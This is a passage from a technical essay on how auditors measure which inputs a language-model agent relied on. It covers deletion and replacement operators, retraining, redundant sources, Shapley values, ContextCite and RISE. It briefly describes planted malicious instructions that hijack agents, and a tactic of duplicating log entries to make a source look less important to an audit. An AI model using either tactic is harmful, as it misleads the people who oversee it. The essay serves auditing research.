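On long reviews the gap tended to reverse, with four of the seven models showing higher win rates for replacement text than for deletion. Basu and Chakraborty suggest that deleting most of a long review leaves a badly degraded input, while replacement keeps its natural length, but they did not test this explanation separately. If it is right, it matters for agents, whose logs are often much longer than a film review. Either way, an auditor can't correct for the operator by subtracting a fixed number of points from every deletion score.

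With deletion, 18 of the 56 combinations of model, task and explanation method fell below 50%, and 14 of those 18 used gradients. In some of them, the gradient method scored an opening "a" highest and ignored the adjectives. Basu and Chakraborty call explanations below 50% anti-faithful, but the label is too strong for many of the 18, since nine are within five points of 50% and only two are below 40%. A fairer summary is that about a third of the explanations showed no sign of beating random tokens. Raw comprehensiveness and sufficiency scores would not have revealed this.

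The win rates also depended on how many tokens were kept and how the prompt was worded. With GPT-2 on German text, the gradient method had a higher win rate than attention when 10% of the tokens were kept (54.5% against 47.2%) but a much lower one when half were kept (42.0% against 66.6%). Rewording the prompt for GPT-2 on e-SNLI raised the gradient method's win rate from 14.7% to 68.6%.

Basu and Chakraborty removed 80% of the tokens, which is more than most audits would remove. A leave-one-out test removes only one source, so it probably does less damage, although an agent's log has dependencies between its parts that a film review lacks.

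### Replacing the text

Replacement text fills the empty slot, keeps the input at its normal length and preserves most of the grammar. It also works when the auditor can reach a model only through an API, the interface a provider uses to sell access to a model without releasing it.

Replacement text adds information that can itself change the model's output. If an investigator swaps the refund agent's order record for that of a customer whose parcel arrived, the new record gives the agent a reason to refuse. The refund probability then drops both because the evidence of non-delivery is gone and because the new record shows a delivery. The wrong name on the record might also look like fraud. A neutral order record may not exist, because every order record shows something about the delivery.

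Generated text can fail in the opposite way, by restoring the fact the investigator meant to remove. If another model fills the gap after reading the customer's complaint about a missing parcel, it will most likely write a record of a missing parcel. Basu and Chakraborty acknowledge a similar risk with their borrowed text, which may preserve some of the relevant signal and so cause the test to underestimate faithfulness.

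Operators that block the model's attention add no foreign text. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen, 2026) shows the advantage of blocking attention in a comparison of ways to hide parts of breast MRI scans from a classifier. The study measured the classifier's average confidence as more of the scan was hidden, starting with the regions that an explanation ranked highest, so a lower score means a better explanation. When the regions were painted black, six explanation methods scored between 0.346 and 0.358, and a random ranking scored 0.355. When attention to the regions was blocked instead, the six methods scored between 0.336 and 0.417, and the random ranking scored 0.512. Painting the regions black had therefore obscured a real difference between the explanations and chance. The two best methods also swapped places between some operators, but the differences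 between their scores were within the margin of error.

Blocking attention requires access to the model's internals, which API customers don't have. Researchers who switch off components inside a model must also choose what to replace those components with.

No operator is best for every model. Mask tokens were among the least disruptive options for BERT, which was pretrained to predict the words they hide. GPT-2 had no such training, and on short film reviews Basu and Chakraborty found that its attention explanations had a win rate of 59.8% with deletion but about 13% with two kinds of mask. An auditor who used the operator that worked best for BERT on GPT-2 would have got meaningless results.

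### Comparing with random deletions

Removing any tokens damages the input, and a random baseline is meant to subtract the effect of that damage from the score. In *An Empirical Study on Explanations in Out-of-Domain Settings*, Chrysostomou and Aletras (2022) trained BERT on one kind of review and tested it on others. Comprehensiveness and sufficiency often improved on the unfamiliar reviews, although they had expected explanations to become less faithful there. For a model trained on Yelp reviews, the comprehensiveness of one explanation method, DeepLift, rose from 0.16 on Yelp to 0.23 on long film reviews. But the score for randomly chosen tokens also rose, from 0.12 to 0.19. The gap was 0.04 in both cases, so the apparent improvement came entirely from the model being easier to disturb on film reviews.

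It is easy to make the same mistake with agents, because they regularly work on material their developers didn't anticipate. An auditor could compare the effect of deleting the order record with the effect of deleting an irrelevant source of similar length and form, such as the reply to a lookup of the customer's newsletter preferences. Suppose that deleting the newsletter reply lowers the refund probability from 0.95 to 0.60. A missing reply can then lower the probability by 0.35 even when its content is irrelevant. The drop of 0.90 from deleting the order record is still convincing, but a drop of 0.30 from deleting a third source is not enough to show that the agent used it.

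A baseline corrects only for the damage that both deletions cause. A missing order record may disrupt the agent far more than missing newsletter preferences, because the agent needs an order record to process any refund, whatever the record contains. There may also be few suitable controls, since a trajectory with six sources offers at most five. Random tokens provide an almost unlimited supply, but with Basu and Chakraborty's 50 random sets, each evaluation takes about 50 times as much computation.

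### Removing part of each word

If deleting words outright causes the trouble, an investigator could weaken them instead. Zhao and Aletras (2023), in *Incorporating Attribution Importance for Improving Faithfulness Metrics*, did this with the vector of numbers that represents each token inside the model. To test comprehensiveness, they set randomly chosen entries in each vector to zero, in proportion to the token's importance score, so a token with a score of 0.8 loses about 80% of its entries.

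In a test of how often each metric scored a real explanation above a random one, the softened version of comprehensiveness did so 52.9% of the time, compared with 39.4% for the ordinary version. For sufficiency, the figures were 46.2% and 34.9%. These are clear improvements, but choosing at random would achieve 50% if there were no ties. The test also assumes that real explanations are more faithful than random ones, which Basu and Chakraborty's results call into question for about a third of their cases.

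Huang and Chan found another flaw in a later version of these scores for models that generate text. When an explanation method gives high scores to many words, the sufficiency test keeps more of the text, which preserves more of the prediction. On long film reviews, random importance scores did better on sufficiency than DeepLift's scores (0.132 versus 0.087, where higher is better) because they kept more words, about 80 on average versus about 20.

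Their remedy is to make every method keep the same expected share of the words. They raise each importance score $s_i$ to a power $\alpha$, chosen so that the average over the *m* words equals a target $\pi$:

$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} s_i^{\alpha} = \pi$$

For example, two words with scores of 0.25 and 0.81 have an average of 0.53. If the target is 0.70, raising both scores to the power of 0.5 gives 0.5 and 0.9, which have the target average and keep the words in the same ranking. After this correction, the average sufficiency score for random importance fell below DeepLift's on both models tested. Even so, most explanation methods beat random scores only when more than half of the words were kept.

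Huang and Chan note that the weakened inputs may still differ from natural text. No sentence in the training data contains a word with part of its vector missing. It is also unclear what partial removal would mean for an agent's evidence, since erasing half of the vector for "lost" does not change the report to mean that the parcel was half lost. Like blocking attention, the method requires access to the model's internals.

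### Training the model again

Hooker and colleagues proposed the most thorough fix, ROAR ("remove and retrain"). An investigator uses an explanation method to rank the pixels in every training and test image, replaces the top-ranked ones with an average color, and trains a new model from scratch on the altered images. The altered test images then resemble the new model's training data. If the new model is still much less accurate than the original, the missing pixels probably held information that was hard to get from the remaining ones.

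But the new model never made the decision under investigation. Suppose the auditor trains a new refund agent on thousands of cases without order records. It might learn to issue refunds based on customers' notes and be right in most cases. The order record would then look unimportant, even though the original agent would have refused the refund without it. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that the model they evaluate is not the one that produced the explanations. *GANMEX* (2020) makes the same point, describing ROAR as more of an indicator of a dataset's key features.

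Hooker and colleagues demonstrated ROAR on generated examples of 16 numbers each, with a hidden value that determined the correct answer. Only the first four numbers contained any of this value, but all 16 contained a shared random disturbance that was typically about ten times as strong. They fitted a simple linear model and removed numbers according to what they considered the worst possible ranking, starting with the 12 that contained none of the hidden value. Accuracy fell quickly when they did not retrain the model, but when they did, it held up until they began to remove the first four numbers. They concluded that the test without retraining had wrongly scored a bad ranking as good.

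But the original model was using the other 12 numbers. They show how large the disturbance is, so a model can subtract it from the first four and recover the hidden value. If *a* lists how strongly each number carries the hidden value and *d* how strongly it carries the disturbance, and each number also has a little independent noise, the best-fitting weights are

$$w \propto a - \frac{d \cdot a}{\lVert d \rVert^2 + 0.01}\, d$$

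For the last 12 numbers, *a* is zero but the second term usually isn't, so they get weights too. Removing them disrupted the subtraction, and the test without retraining correctly registered a loss. The retrained models learned to cancel the disturbance using only the first four numbers. ROAR correctly showed that the task can be done without the 12 numbers, but the original model had depended on them.

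Retraining also has technical problems. The pattern of gaps can reveal the label. If an explanation method always blanks the start of positive reviews and the end of negative ones, the new model can learn to classify reviews by where the gap is. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) identifies a persistent bias toward blurry explanations.

*Rethinking Explanation Evaluation under the Retraining Scheme* (Cai, Ardoin and colleagues, 2025) traces another distortion to features that count against the model's answer. For example, if a classifier labels a news story as business, the word "election" might get a negative score because it points more strongly to politics. ROAR removes the words with the highest scores and leaves "election" in place. The retrained model can then learn that the word sometimes appears in business stories, which keeps its accuracy higher than it should be.

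Their solution keeps the highest-ranked features instead of removing them, and adjusts the existing model instead of training a new one. The version that needs the least compute changes only the final layer, which turns the model's internal summary into a category. It runs about 100 times as fast as full retraining when it uses a tenth of the data and a tenth of the training passes. Because everything before the final layer stays the same, the result is closer to the original model. But the method still measures an altered model's accuracy across a dataset, while an auditor wants to know why the original model made one decision.

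*F-Fidelity* (Zheng, Shirani and colleagues, 2024) fine-tunes the model only once, on inputs with random parts removed. The removed parts don't depend on any explanation, so the gaps can't reveal what an explanation contains. The test then never removes more than the training did. If the training removed up to 10% of a 200-word text, the test removes at most 20 words, even if the explanation names 50.

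The F-Fidelity paper tested its method by adding increasing amounts of random noise to a good explanation. A sound metric should rank the resulting explanations from least to most noisy. In one image experiment, where perfect agreement would have given a correlation of −1, F-Fidelity scored −0.60. Plain deletion scored 0.81 and ROAR 0.99, so both ranked the explanations in nearly the reverse order. On short film-review sentences, however, plain deletion already ranked the explanations perfectly, so F-Fidelity could not improve on it. The case for F-Fidelity is therefore much stronger for images than for text.

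Hase and colleagues instead trained models to handle inputs with missing tokens. For each training example, they added a copy with most of its tokens removed and the same correct answer. The models lost an average of 0.7 points of accuracy across six datasets, but their accuracy on inputs with missing tokens improved by up to 22.9 points. An investigator can then run deletion tests on the same model that makes the decisions.

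On a set of yes-or-no questions, the best explanations a random search found had a comprehensiveness of 0.56 for ordinary models and 0.32 for the specially trained ones. Hase and colleagues take this as evidence that unfamiliar inputs had inflated the ordinary scores. That is plausible, but the special training also taught the models to give the same answer when most of the text was missing, which would lower comprehensiveness even if the ordinary scores had not been inflated. Such training would be dangerous for an agent, because a refund agent could learn to issue the same refund when the order record is missing.

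All of these repairs require training the model, which most auditors can't do. Basu and Chakraborty point out that F-Fidelity requires access to the model's weights and new training for each dataset, so it can't be used on models available only through an API. Some providers let customers fine-tune a model, but the fine-tuned model is different from the one that ran the agent.

### A necessity score that put two models in the wrong order

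Jia, Benton and Easley (2026), in *Faithfulness as Information Flow*, report what looks like a direct failure of a removal test. They studied models that write out their reasoning before answering, and they wanted to know whether the answer depended on the reasoning. Their necessity score hides the written reasoning by blocking the model's attention to it, and compares the answer probabilities before and after:

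$$\text{necessity} = D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p(A \mid P, C)\,\|\,p(A \mid P)\big)$$

*P* is the prompt, *C* the written reasoning and *A* the answer. $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much two sets of probabilities differ. With two possible answers, if hiding the reasoning lowers the chosen answer's probability from 0.99 to 0.90, the score is about 0.07. A drop from 0.99 to 0.10 gives a score of about 2.2.

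Jia and colleagues compared two models, Qwen3-8B and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-14B, on difficult science questions with a hint in the prompt, using only cases in which the hint had changed the model's answer. Four other language models judged whether the written reasoning acknowledged the hint's influence. Qwen's did so in 89.4% of cases and DeepSeek's in 54.3%, so Jia and colleagues considered Qwen the more faithful model. But Qwen's necessity score was lower, by a statistically significant margin. They concluded that the score alone does not reliably show which model is more faithful.

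The finding is weaker than it sounds because the judges' ranking doesn't establish which model should have had the higher necessity score. The hint stays in the prompt when the reasoning is hidden, so a model that writes "the hint suggests B" could still answer B without having written that. Its reasoning would be accurate about the hint but unnecessary for the answer. Jia and colleagues say that the properties they measure are logically independent, and that reasoning can be informative about an answer without causing it.

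A second measure of necessity, based on the share of the gradient that falls on the reasoning, ranked the two models in the opposite order. At least one of the measures must be misleading for comparing these models, and the experiment can't show which. Jia and colleagues also found that a related score, which hides the prompt instead of the reasoning, varied erratically with how certain the model was of its answer. The same problem could arise with agents that are almost sure of their next action. These findings all concern a model's own reasoning, though, and hiding a retrieved document or a tool's reply might work better or worse.

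### When the operators agree

Basu and Chakraborty recommend reporting results for more than one operator and treating agreement as strong evidence. This is sound up to a point, because the operators change the text in different ways. Deletion shortens it, while replacement adds foreign content instead. If attention explanations for Qwen win 77.3% of the time with one operator and 77.5% with the other, neither the shortening nor the foreign content is likely to explain the result.

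Their check on this reasoning is weak, however. In four cases where the explanation picked out words like "a" and ignored the adjectives, its win rate was zero under both operators. In cases they describe as genuinely faithful, its win rate was high under both, but they called those cases faithful mainly because of the high win rate. An independent check would need models built so that their reliance on each input is known.

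Two operators can also agree on average but disagree about particular decisions. Suppose an explanation beats chance in 77% of examples with each operator. It might beat chance with both operators in all of those examples, or in as few as 54% of the total. Researchers comparing explanation methods can tolerate this disagreement, but an auditor is usually investigating a single decision, such as one refund.

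Cutting, masking and replacing a record share some flaws. They all leave in place anything the agent wrote about the record before acting, and they all leave later steps in the log that no longer fit what came before. The three operators will therefore give similar results even when none of them has fully removed the record's content from the log.

When the two results disagree, Basu and Chakraborty suggest treating them as informative bounds. The true value may still lie outside those bounds, because both results may be too high or both too low. There is also no accepted standard for settling the disagreement. *Unifying VXAI* (Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 362 publications on evaluating explanations, sorted their metrics into 41 groups and found no standard protocol.

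For the refund agent, an auditor could delete the database's reply, delete both the lookup and the reply, and replace the reply with one that leaves the delivery status blank, all in separate tests. The auditor could then make the equivalent changes to the newsletter lookup for comparison. If the refund probability falls below 0.10 with every change to the order lookup and stays above 0.90 with every change to the newsletter lookup, the removal method is unlikely to explain the result. If the three changes to the order lookup instead give probabilities of 0.05, 0.60 and 0.85, the auditor should report all three without certifying whether the agent used the order record.

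## When two sources carry the same information

Premise 3, that no other source replaces a deleted one, is hard to defend for an agent's log because the same fact can appear in a tool's output, a forwarded email and the agent's own notes.

### Two reports of one lost parcel

Suppose the refund agent also has a courier's email reporting the lost parcel, and either report is enough for a refund. A stricter agent issues a refund only when it has both, because its company requires two matching reports. An investigator measures each agent's probability of issuing a refund with both reports, with each one alone, and with neither.

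| Reports present | Either report is enough | Refund requires both |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Order record only | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| Courier's email only | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| Both | 0.95 | 0.95 |

Deleting only the record or only the email leaves the first agent's probability at 0.95. Both leave-one-out scores are therefore 0, the same as for a source the agent ignores. Deleting both lowers the probability by 0.90. On the logarithmic scale, the single deletions also score 0, and the joint deletion scores 2.94.

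For the stricter agent, deleting either report alone lowers the probability from 0.95 to 0.05. The two scores of 0.90 add up to 1.80, twice the effect of deleting both reports and more than any probability can fall. Each score is correct as a measure of necessity, because this agent would have refused the refund if either report had been missing. An auditor would be wrong only if they read the scores as shares of the credit.

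If the effects of deleting each source alone add up to less than the effect of deleting both together, this suggests that the sources overlap. A sum greater than the joint effect suggests that they work in combination. But the auditor has to run the joint deletion to make this comparison, and if both sources score 0 when deleted alone, the auditor has no reason to pick that pair out of a long log.

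### How often facts repeat

In *One Fact, Many Places*, Yuan, Yao and colleagues (2026) measured how common such copies are in two benchmarks of questions about long documents. One question asks what share of voters saw more mudslinging than in past elections. The answer, 92%, appears in a chart on page 7, which the benchmark lists as the evidence. It also appears in the text of page 7 and in both a chart and a sentence on page 34.

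In the main sample from the first benchmark, 19.5% of questions had an exact copy of a required fact outside the listed evidence. Copies were much more common in financial reports, affecting 14 of 26 questions, because these reports give the same figure in several statements. In the second benchmark, where the model receives passages that a search system selected for relevance, the rate was 28%. Claude, an AI model, annotated the questions. Two human reviewers who checked a sample found copies for 2 of the 15 questions per benchmark that Claude had marked as having none, so the true rates are probably higher.

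The researchers then took questions that a model had answered correctly with a copy of the listed evidence in its input, and hid the listed evidence. Qwen2.5-VL-7B still answered 86.2% of them correctly, but only 31.0% when the researchers hid every copy they knew of. Across four models, between 41% and 56% of the answers stayed correct without the listed evidence but became wrong when every known copy was hidden. The samples had only 25 to 32 questions per model, but the gap is large for all four. For each of the answers that changed only when every known copy was hidden, a single-deletion test would correctly find the listed evidence unnecessary, and a careless auditor would conclude that the answer did not depend on the document.

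Yuan and colleagues therefore recommend deleting every copy of a fact at once, which tests whether the answer depends on the fact. For the first refund agent, this gives the joint effect of 0.90. Finding the copies is difficult. A program that searched for copies and checked them achieved 78% of the effect of hiding all the annotated ones. A cruder rule, which hid every region containing the key words or numbers, reduced correct answers at least as much but covered three times the area. This brings back the problem of damaged, unfamiliar inputs.

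Even with every known copy hidden, GPT-6.1 Sol answered 53.1% of its questions correctly. The annotation may have missed some copies, and the model may have guessed some answers or remembered them from training. Deleting log entries can't remove what the model remembers from training. Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026) found in *Cited but Unused* that leave-one-out scores were only slightly to moderately better than chance at separating remembered claims from claims taken from the supplied passages.

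### Sharing the credit

Lloyd Shapley proposed a way to divide the winnings of a team among its members in 1953, and researchers now apply it to the parts of a model's input. An investigator adds the sources one at a time and records how much each one raises the probability when it arrives. The Shapley value of a source is its average contribution over every possible order of arrival:

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\big[f(S \cup \{i\}) - f(S)\big]$$

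*N* is the full set of *n* sources, *S* is the set that arrived before source *i*, and *f* is the probability of a refund with only the listed sources present. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the sources in *S* come first. With only the order record *R* and the email *E*, there are two orders, so the formula reduces to

$$\phi_R = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[f(R) - f(\varnothing)\big] + \tfrac{1}{2}\big[f(R,E) - f(E)\big]$$

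When either report is enough, the first to arrive contributes 0.90 and the second contributes nothing. When the refund requires both, the first contributes nothing and the second contributes 0.90. Averaged over the two orders, the record and the email each have a Shapley value of 0.45 in both cases. Shapley values always add up to the joint effect, which avoids scores that sum to 0 or 1.80, but here they are identical for two agents that behave in opposite ways.

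A third agent would get the same values if each report independently raised the probability by 0.45. So a Shapley value of 0.45 for each report is compatible with a drop of 0, 0.45 or 0.90 when the auditor deletes the record.

The four probabilities themselves do distinguish the three agents, and the averaging discards the difference. The investigator can recover it by calculating an interaction term from the same runs:

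$$f(R,E) - f(R) - f(E) + f(\varnothing)$$

The interaction between the two reports equals −0.90 when either report alone is enough to justify the refund, 0.90 when the refund requires both, and 0 when the reports contribute independently. An auditor who reports Shapley values for sources should also report their interactions.

Researchers disagree about how much credit two copies deserve. In *Do Explanations Explain?*, Khakzar, Khorsandi and colleagues (2022) argue for equal credit. They generated pairs of image patches that pushed a classifier to the same output, whether alone or together, and expected a sound explanation method to credit both patches equally. Shapley values meet this standard when computed exactly. But in *Reliable Explanations or Random Noise?*, Sengupta, Maharjan and colleagues (2026) propose that merging two redundant features into one should leave the remaining feature's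 score unchanged. For the refund agent, this means the record should score 0.90 with or without the email, because it scores 0.90 as the only report. By the same reasoning, the email should also score 0.90.

A similar dispute arises when an outcome requires two inputs. In *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) consider a function that returns the smaller of two numbers. The first number rises from 0 to 1 and the second from 0 to 3. The Shapley method gives each number half of the credit for the final value of 1. Their own method, integrated gradients, raises both numbers in proportion and credits whichever one determines the output along the way. The first number is always smaller, so it gets all the credit. Sundararajan and colleagues call a preference for either result "somewhat subjective".

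Equal credit also makes the result depend on repetition. Suppose someone forwards the courier's email twice more, so that the agent has one order record and three copies of the email, and any one of the four is enough. Each item then has a Shapley value of 0.90/4 = 0.225. The courier's share rises from 0.45 to 0.675 and the record's halves, although the agent has learned nothing new. Anyone who can add text to an agent's log could make an inconvenient source look less important this way.

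### The cost of testing every subset

Calculating Shapley values or interactions in full requires a run for every subset of the sources. With *n* sources, that is $2^n$ runs, compared with *n* + 1 for leave-one-out. For a trajectory of 23 items, leave-one-out takes 24 runs and the full calculation takes about 8.4 million. At one run per second, the full calculation would take 97 days for a single decision. A document of 98 sentences has about $3 \times 10^{29}$ subsets.

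Proving that a source had no influence takes just as much computation. Khakzar and colleagues count a feature as null only if adding it to any combination of the other features leaves the output unchanged, which requires comparing $2^{n-1}$ pairs of runs for each source. This is much stricter than a leave-one-out score of 0. The courier's email fails the stricter test, because adding it to an otherwise empty log raises the probability by 0.90.

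Investigators can save most of the computation by estimating Shapley values from a sample, adding the sources in random orders and averaging each one's contributions. When either report is enough, the record's contribution in any one order is 0 or 0.90, each half of the time, with a standard deviation of 0.45. Reducing the standard error to 0.045 takes 100 orders, or about 2,300 runs for 23 sources. Deleting every pair of sources would take only 253 runs and would expose any fact with exactly two copies, but it would miss facts with three or more.

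*ContextCite* uses far fewer runs than either approach. An investigator takes these steps:

1. Choose random subsets of the context, keeping each source with a probability of one half.
2. Measure the probability *p* of the model's original response with each subset, and convert it to log-odds, $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$, which can take any value from minus to plus infinity.
3. Fit a linear formula that predicts the log-odds from which sources are present. The fitting method, LASSO, penalizes large weights and sets most of them to exactly zero.
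4. Use each source's weight in the formula as its score.

Random subsets help with redundancy because, when two sources carry the same fact, about a quarter of the runs exclude both, or 8 runs out of 32. This becomes much less likely as the number of copies grows. With six copies, only one run in 64 excludes them all, so there is a 60% chance that every run in a set of 32 includes the fact. The investigator would then see a high probability in every run and might conclude that none of the six sources mattered.

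Like the Shapley value, the weights in the linear formula do not distinguish the refund agent that needs only one report from the one that needs both. The log-odds are 2.94 where the refund probability is 0.95, and −2.94 where it is 0.05. If an investigator fits the formula to all four combinations of reports without the penalty, each report gets a weight of 2.94 for both agents. Only the constant differs, at −1.47 for the agent that needs one report and −4.42 for the agent that needs both. The formula fits both agents poorly. For the agent that needs only one report, it predicts a refund probability of 0.19 with neither report, when the true probability is 0.05. A poor fit can warn an auditor that sources interact, but an auditor who looks only at the weights will miss that warning.

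ContextCite reports that linear formulas often fit well. In its main example, about the weather in Antarctica, two sentences were mostly responsible for the response, and deleting both had about the same effect as the sum of deleting each alone. ContextCite also uses LASSO because few sources seemed to matter for each statement. But it counted a source as relevant only if excluding it changed the response's probability by a factor of at least two. If sources were excluded one at a time, as the wording suggests, two copies of a fact would both have counted as irrelevant, and the data would have looked sparser than they were.

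With 32 runs, *ContextCite* matched or outperformed the alternatives, including leave-one-out, on Wikipedia questions, questions that draw on several documents, and news summaries. These tests measured how well the scores predicted the effects of further deletions, so they could not show which of two copies a model had used. In a separate experiment, closer to what an auditor needs, the context contained planted malicious instructions. When the attack worked, the method ranked the planted text first more than 95% of the time. This is encouraging for investigations of hijacked agents, but a planted instruction usually has no legitimate duplicate elsewhere in the log.

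### Scoring only unique information

A different approach gives a source credit only for information that the rest of the context lacks. Sengupta, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Context Dependence and Reliability in Autoregressive Language Models*, propose such a score, RISE ("Redundancy-Insensitive Scoring of Explanation"). They object to methods that reward repetition. If a safety instruction appears five times and the copies after the first don't change the model's behavior, an explanation should not treat the instruction as five times as important.

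RISE uses conditional mutual information, written $I(C_i; T \mid C_{\setminus i})$. This measures how much knowing source $C_i$ would reduce uncertainty about the model's output *T* for someone who already knew every other source. Leaving out a tiny constant that prevents division by zero, the score is that source's share of the total:

$$\text{RISE}(C_i) = \frac{I(C_i; T \mid C_{\setminus i})}{\sum_j I(C_j; T \mid C_{\setminus j})}$$

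If two sources are exact duplicates, both score 0, because each adds no information once the other is known. Sengupta and colleagues prove this and present it as an advantage. For an auditor, it is the same failure that leave-one-out has, because neither report of the lost parcel gets any credit for the refund.

Dividing by the total can make the result worse. Suppose the customer's note still has the slight influence it had earlier, when deleting it lowered the probability from 0.95 to 0.93. With two interchangeable reports in the log, the note is the only source with unique information, so RISE would give it all of the credit for a refund that depended almost entirely on the reports.

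The method's motivating example has the same problem. Someone asks the way to a café, two people advise turning left, and a third gives different directions. The paper argues that a good explanation should give the first person most of the credit for the left turn and the second almost none. But the formula treats the first two people alike and gives both 0 if their advice is identical. The paper also states that adding a redundant source leaves the original sources' scores unchanged. This is false when the new source copies an original one, because the original's score then falls to 0.

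The experiments don't show a consistent advantage for RISE over ordinary deletion either. On 30 prompts given to GPT-2 with overlapping passages, RISE and leave-one-out deletion scored identically on both measures. In another test, on 20 prompts with duplicated or reworded text, RISE divided credit among duplicates less than deletion did (0.50 against 0.73, where lower is better), but attention weights did better than both, at 0.29.

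RISE also requires a probability distribution over contexts, because mutual information is an average over many cases. An auditor investigating one refund has one log and would have to decide which other logs to include in the average. The score may suit its other proposed use, choosing which passages to leave out of a long prompt, because a passage that adds nothing to the others is safe to drop. But dropping every passage that scores 0 could remove all copies of an essential fact.

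### Impossibility theorems

In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022), Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues show that popular methods of scoring a model's inputs can do no better than random guessing at predicting how the model would behave if an input changed. The theorem applies to methods that are both complete and linear, including Shapley-based scores and integrated gradients. A method is complete if its scores add up to the difference between the model's output and its average output over some set of reference inputs. It is linear if, whenever the model is a sum of separate functions, one for each input, each input's score depends only on its own function.

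The proof is easiest to follow with a single input. Suppose a model uses only an applicant's income to predict whether a bank will approve a loan, and gives this applicant a probability of 0.7. If the model's average output over the reference incomes is 0.5, completeness fixes the score for income at 0.7 − 0.5 = 0.2. The applicant wants to know whether a slightly higher income would help. Near the applicant's actual income, one model's output might rise with income and another's might fall. A mathematician can adjust each model's output at distant incomes so that both averages equal 0.5. Both models then have a score of 0.2, so nobody can tell from the score which model is making the decision.

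Bilodeau and colleagues extend this to any number of inputs and any pair of local behaviors. They treat the user as running a hypothesis test that sees only the score, and prove that in the worst case

$$\text{specificity} \le 1 - \text{sensitivity}$$

Sensitivity is the probability that the test detects a behavior when it is present, and specificity is the probability that the test reports the behavior absent when it is absent. Flipping a coin without looking at the model gives 0.5 for both, which already reaches this limit.

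The theorem requires the input to vary continuously around its actual value, though the researchers expect similar results for discrete inputs with more than a few possible values. It also requires some of the reference inputs to lie outside the range of changes the user is asking about, and the family of possible models to be rich enough to contain the counterexamples, which is true of ordinary neural networks. The guarantee covers the worst model in the family, so it doesn't establish how the methods do on typical ones. To test that, the researchers trained ten neural networks on each of eight datasets. Shapley-based scores and integrated gradients were close to random guessing at predicting whether raising an input would raise the output, and at detecting whether the model was sensitive to an input. Simpler methods such as gradients sometimes did better on tables of data, but no method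 did much better than chance on images.

The theorem doesn't directly cover deletion tests on an agent's log, because each source is either present or absent and the auditor is asking about its complete removal. If the log has only one source, its Shapley value is exactly the effect of deleting it. With two reports, a milder form of the weakness behind the theorem returns, since a Shapley value of 0.45 for one report is compatible with any drop from 0 to 0.90 when that report is deleted.

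Bilodeau and colleagues recommend deciding exactly what one wants to know and then querying the model repeatedly. In an audit, this favors leave-one-out over Shapley values. An auditor who asks whether the agent would have issued the refund without the record can delete the record and rerun the agent. Their theorem concerns complete and linear attribution methods, and Bilodeau and colleagues also prove that gradients can detect sensitivity to sufficiently small changes. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, therefore overstate the theorem when they summarize it as showing that no attribution method can meet a small set of reasonable requirements at once.

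### When single deletions are enough

Leave-one-out can also work well in practice, especially when the system has a few indispensable parts. In *Agents That Matter*, Lu, Huang and colleagues (2026) studied teams of four to six AI agents working on planning, office tasks, web research and programming. They scored each agent by removing it, replacing its model or improving its prompt, and compared leave-one-out scores with Shapley values over all combinations of agents. The two rankings had average correlations of 0.66 to 0.82, depending on the type of change. Leave-one-out used 2.2 to 11.9 times fewer tokens.

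The rankings agreed partly because some agents were essential. If a team can't function without its coordinator, every combination of agents that lacks the coordinator scores near zero, so both methods rank the coordinator first. Recalculating the Shapley values with the essential agent always present lowered the correlation among the remaining agents by 0.113 on average.

Redundancy weakened the agreement between leave-one-out scores and Shapley values much more. In the office tasks, two agents had the same role, and adding the second brought no further gain. Leave-one-out gave most of the agents scores near zero, while the Shapley values reflected what they contributed to smaller teams. The correlation fell to between 0.10 and 0.50. Even so, changing the highest-ranked agents produced similar results under either ranking. A ranking can therefore be good enough for improving a team's average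 performance even if it is a poor record of who contributed to it. Averaging over 100 tasks also made these scores more stable, and an audit of one refund has no such averaging.

Lu and colleagues also tested a shortcut: asking a language model what would have happened without a given agent. On the planning tasks, its predictions disagreed with actual runs in 30% to 52% of cases, mostly because it predicted success when the team failed without that agent. An auditor would be unwise to ask a model whether it could have managed without two reports instead of deleting both to find out.

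### Two models with the same outputs

Even with unlimited computing power, an auditor cannot always determine which evidence a model used by testing subsets of it. Suppose two refund models work like the programs compared earlier. The first always reads both the order record and the courier's email, and issues a refund if either describes a loss. The second reads the email only if the order record shows no loss. When the log contains both reports of a loss, the second model decides without using the email.

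Both models have a refund probability of 0.05 with neither report and 0.95 with only the first, only the second, or both. Leave-one-out scores, Shapley values, interactions and the weights of a linear formula are all calculated from these four probabilities, so they are the same for both models. The argument works for any number of sources and any method of combining the results. Yuan and colleagues similarly conclude that if two regions of a document state the same fact, hiding either or both cannot show which one the model used.

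Editing the reports instead of deleting them wouldn't separate these two models. If the record shows a loss and the email shows a delivery, both models issue the refund, and they do the same if the reports are swapped. Edits can separate other pairs, such as a model that always follows the record when the two sources conflict and one that passes any conflict to a human. But no experiment on inputs and outputs can separate two models that give the same output for every input.

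The argument assumes that the investigator sees only the measured output and that the two models match exactly. A defender of deletion tests can reasonably doubt that real models ever do. A model that combines both reports might be slightly more confident with both than with only one, with a probability of 0.97 instead of 0.95. But a longer input could also produce that difference, so the investigator would need to know how each kind of model behaves before treating it as evidence. Building models whose use of each source is known would help, but the deployed model may not resemble them.

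The second model is also more idealized than the first. Current language models perform some computation on every token in their input, so they don't stop processing their input at the first report. But information from the email may or may not reach the part of the network that produces the decision, and finding out whether it does requires access to the network's internal activations.

A bolder defense is that attribution scores *should* be the same for both models. Sundararajan and colleagues formalized this as implementation invariance, which requires that two networks with equal outputs for all inputs get identical attributions. They describe attribution as "assigning the blame (or credit) for the output to the input features", which doesn't mention how the network is built. They also point out that training can reach different internal settings for the same function by chance, and consider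 it undesirable for explanations to differ for that reason. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) lists Shapley-based scores among those that meet the requirement.

This defense works for an auditor who wants to predict or change the agent's behavior, but not for one who has to enforce a rule about what the agent may consult. If the courier's email were off limits, only the first model would break the rule, but a metric that satisfies implementation invariance would give both models the same scores.

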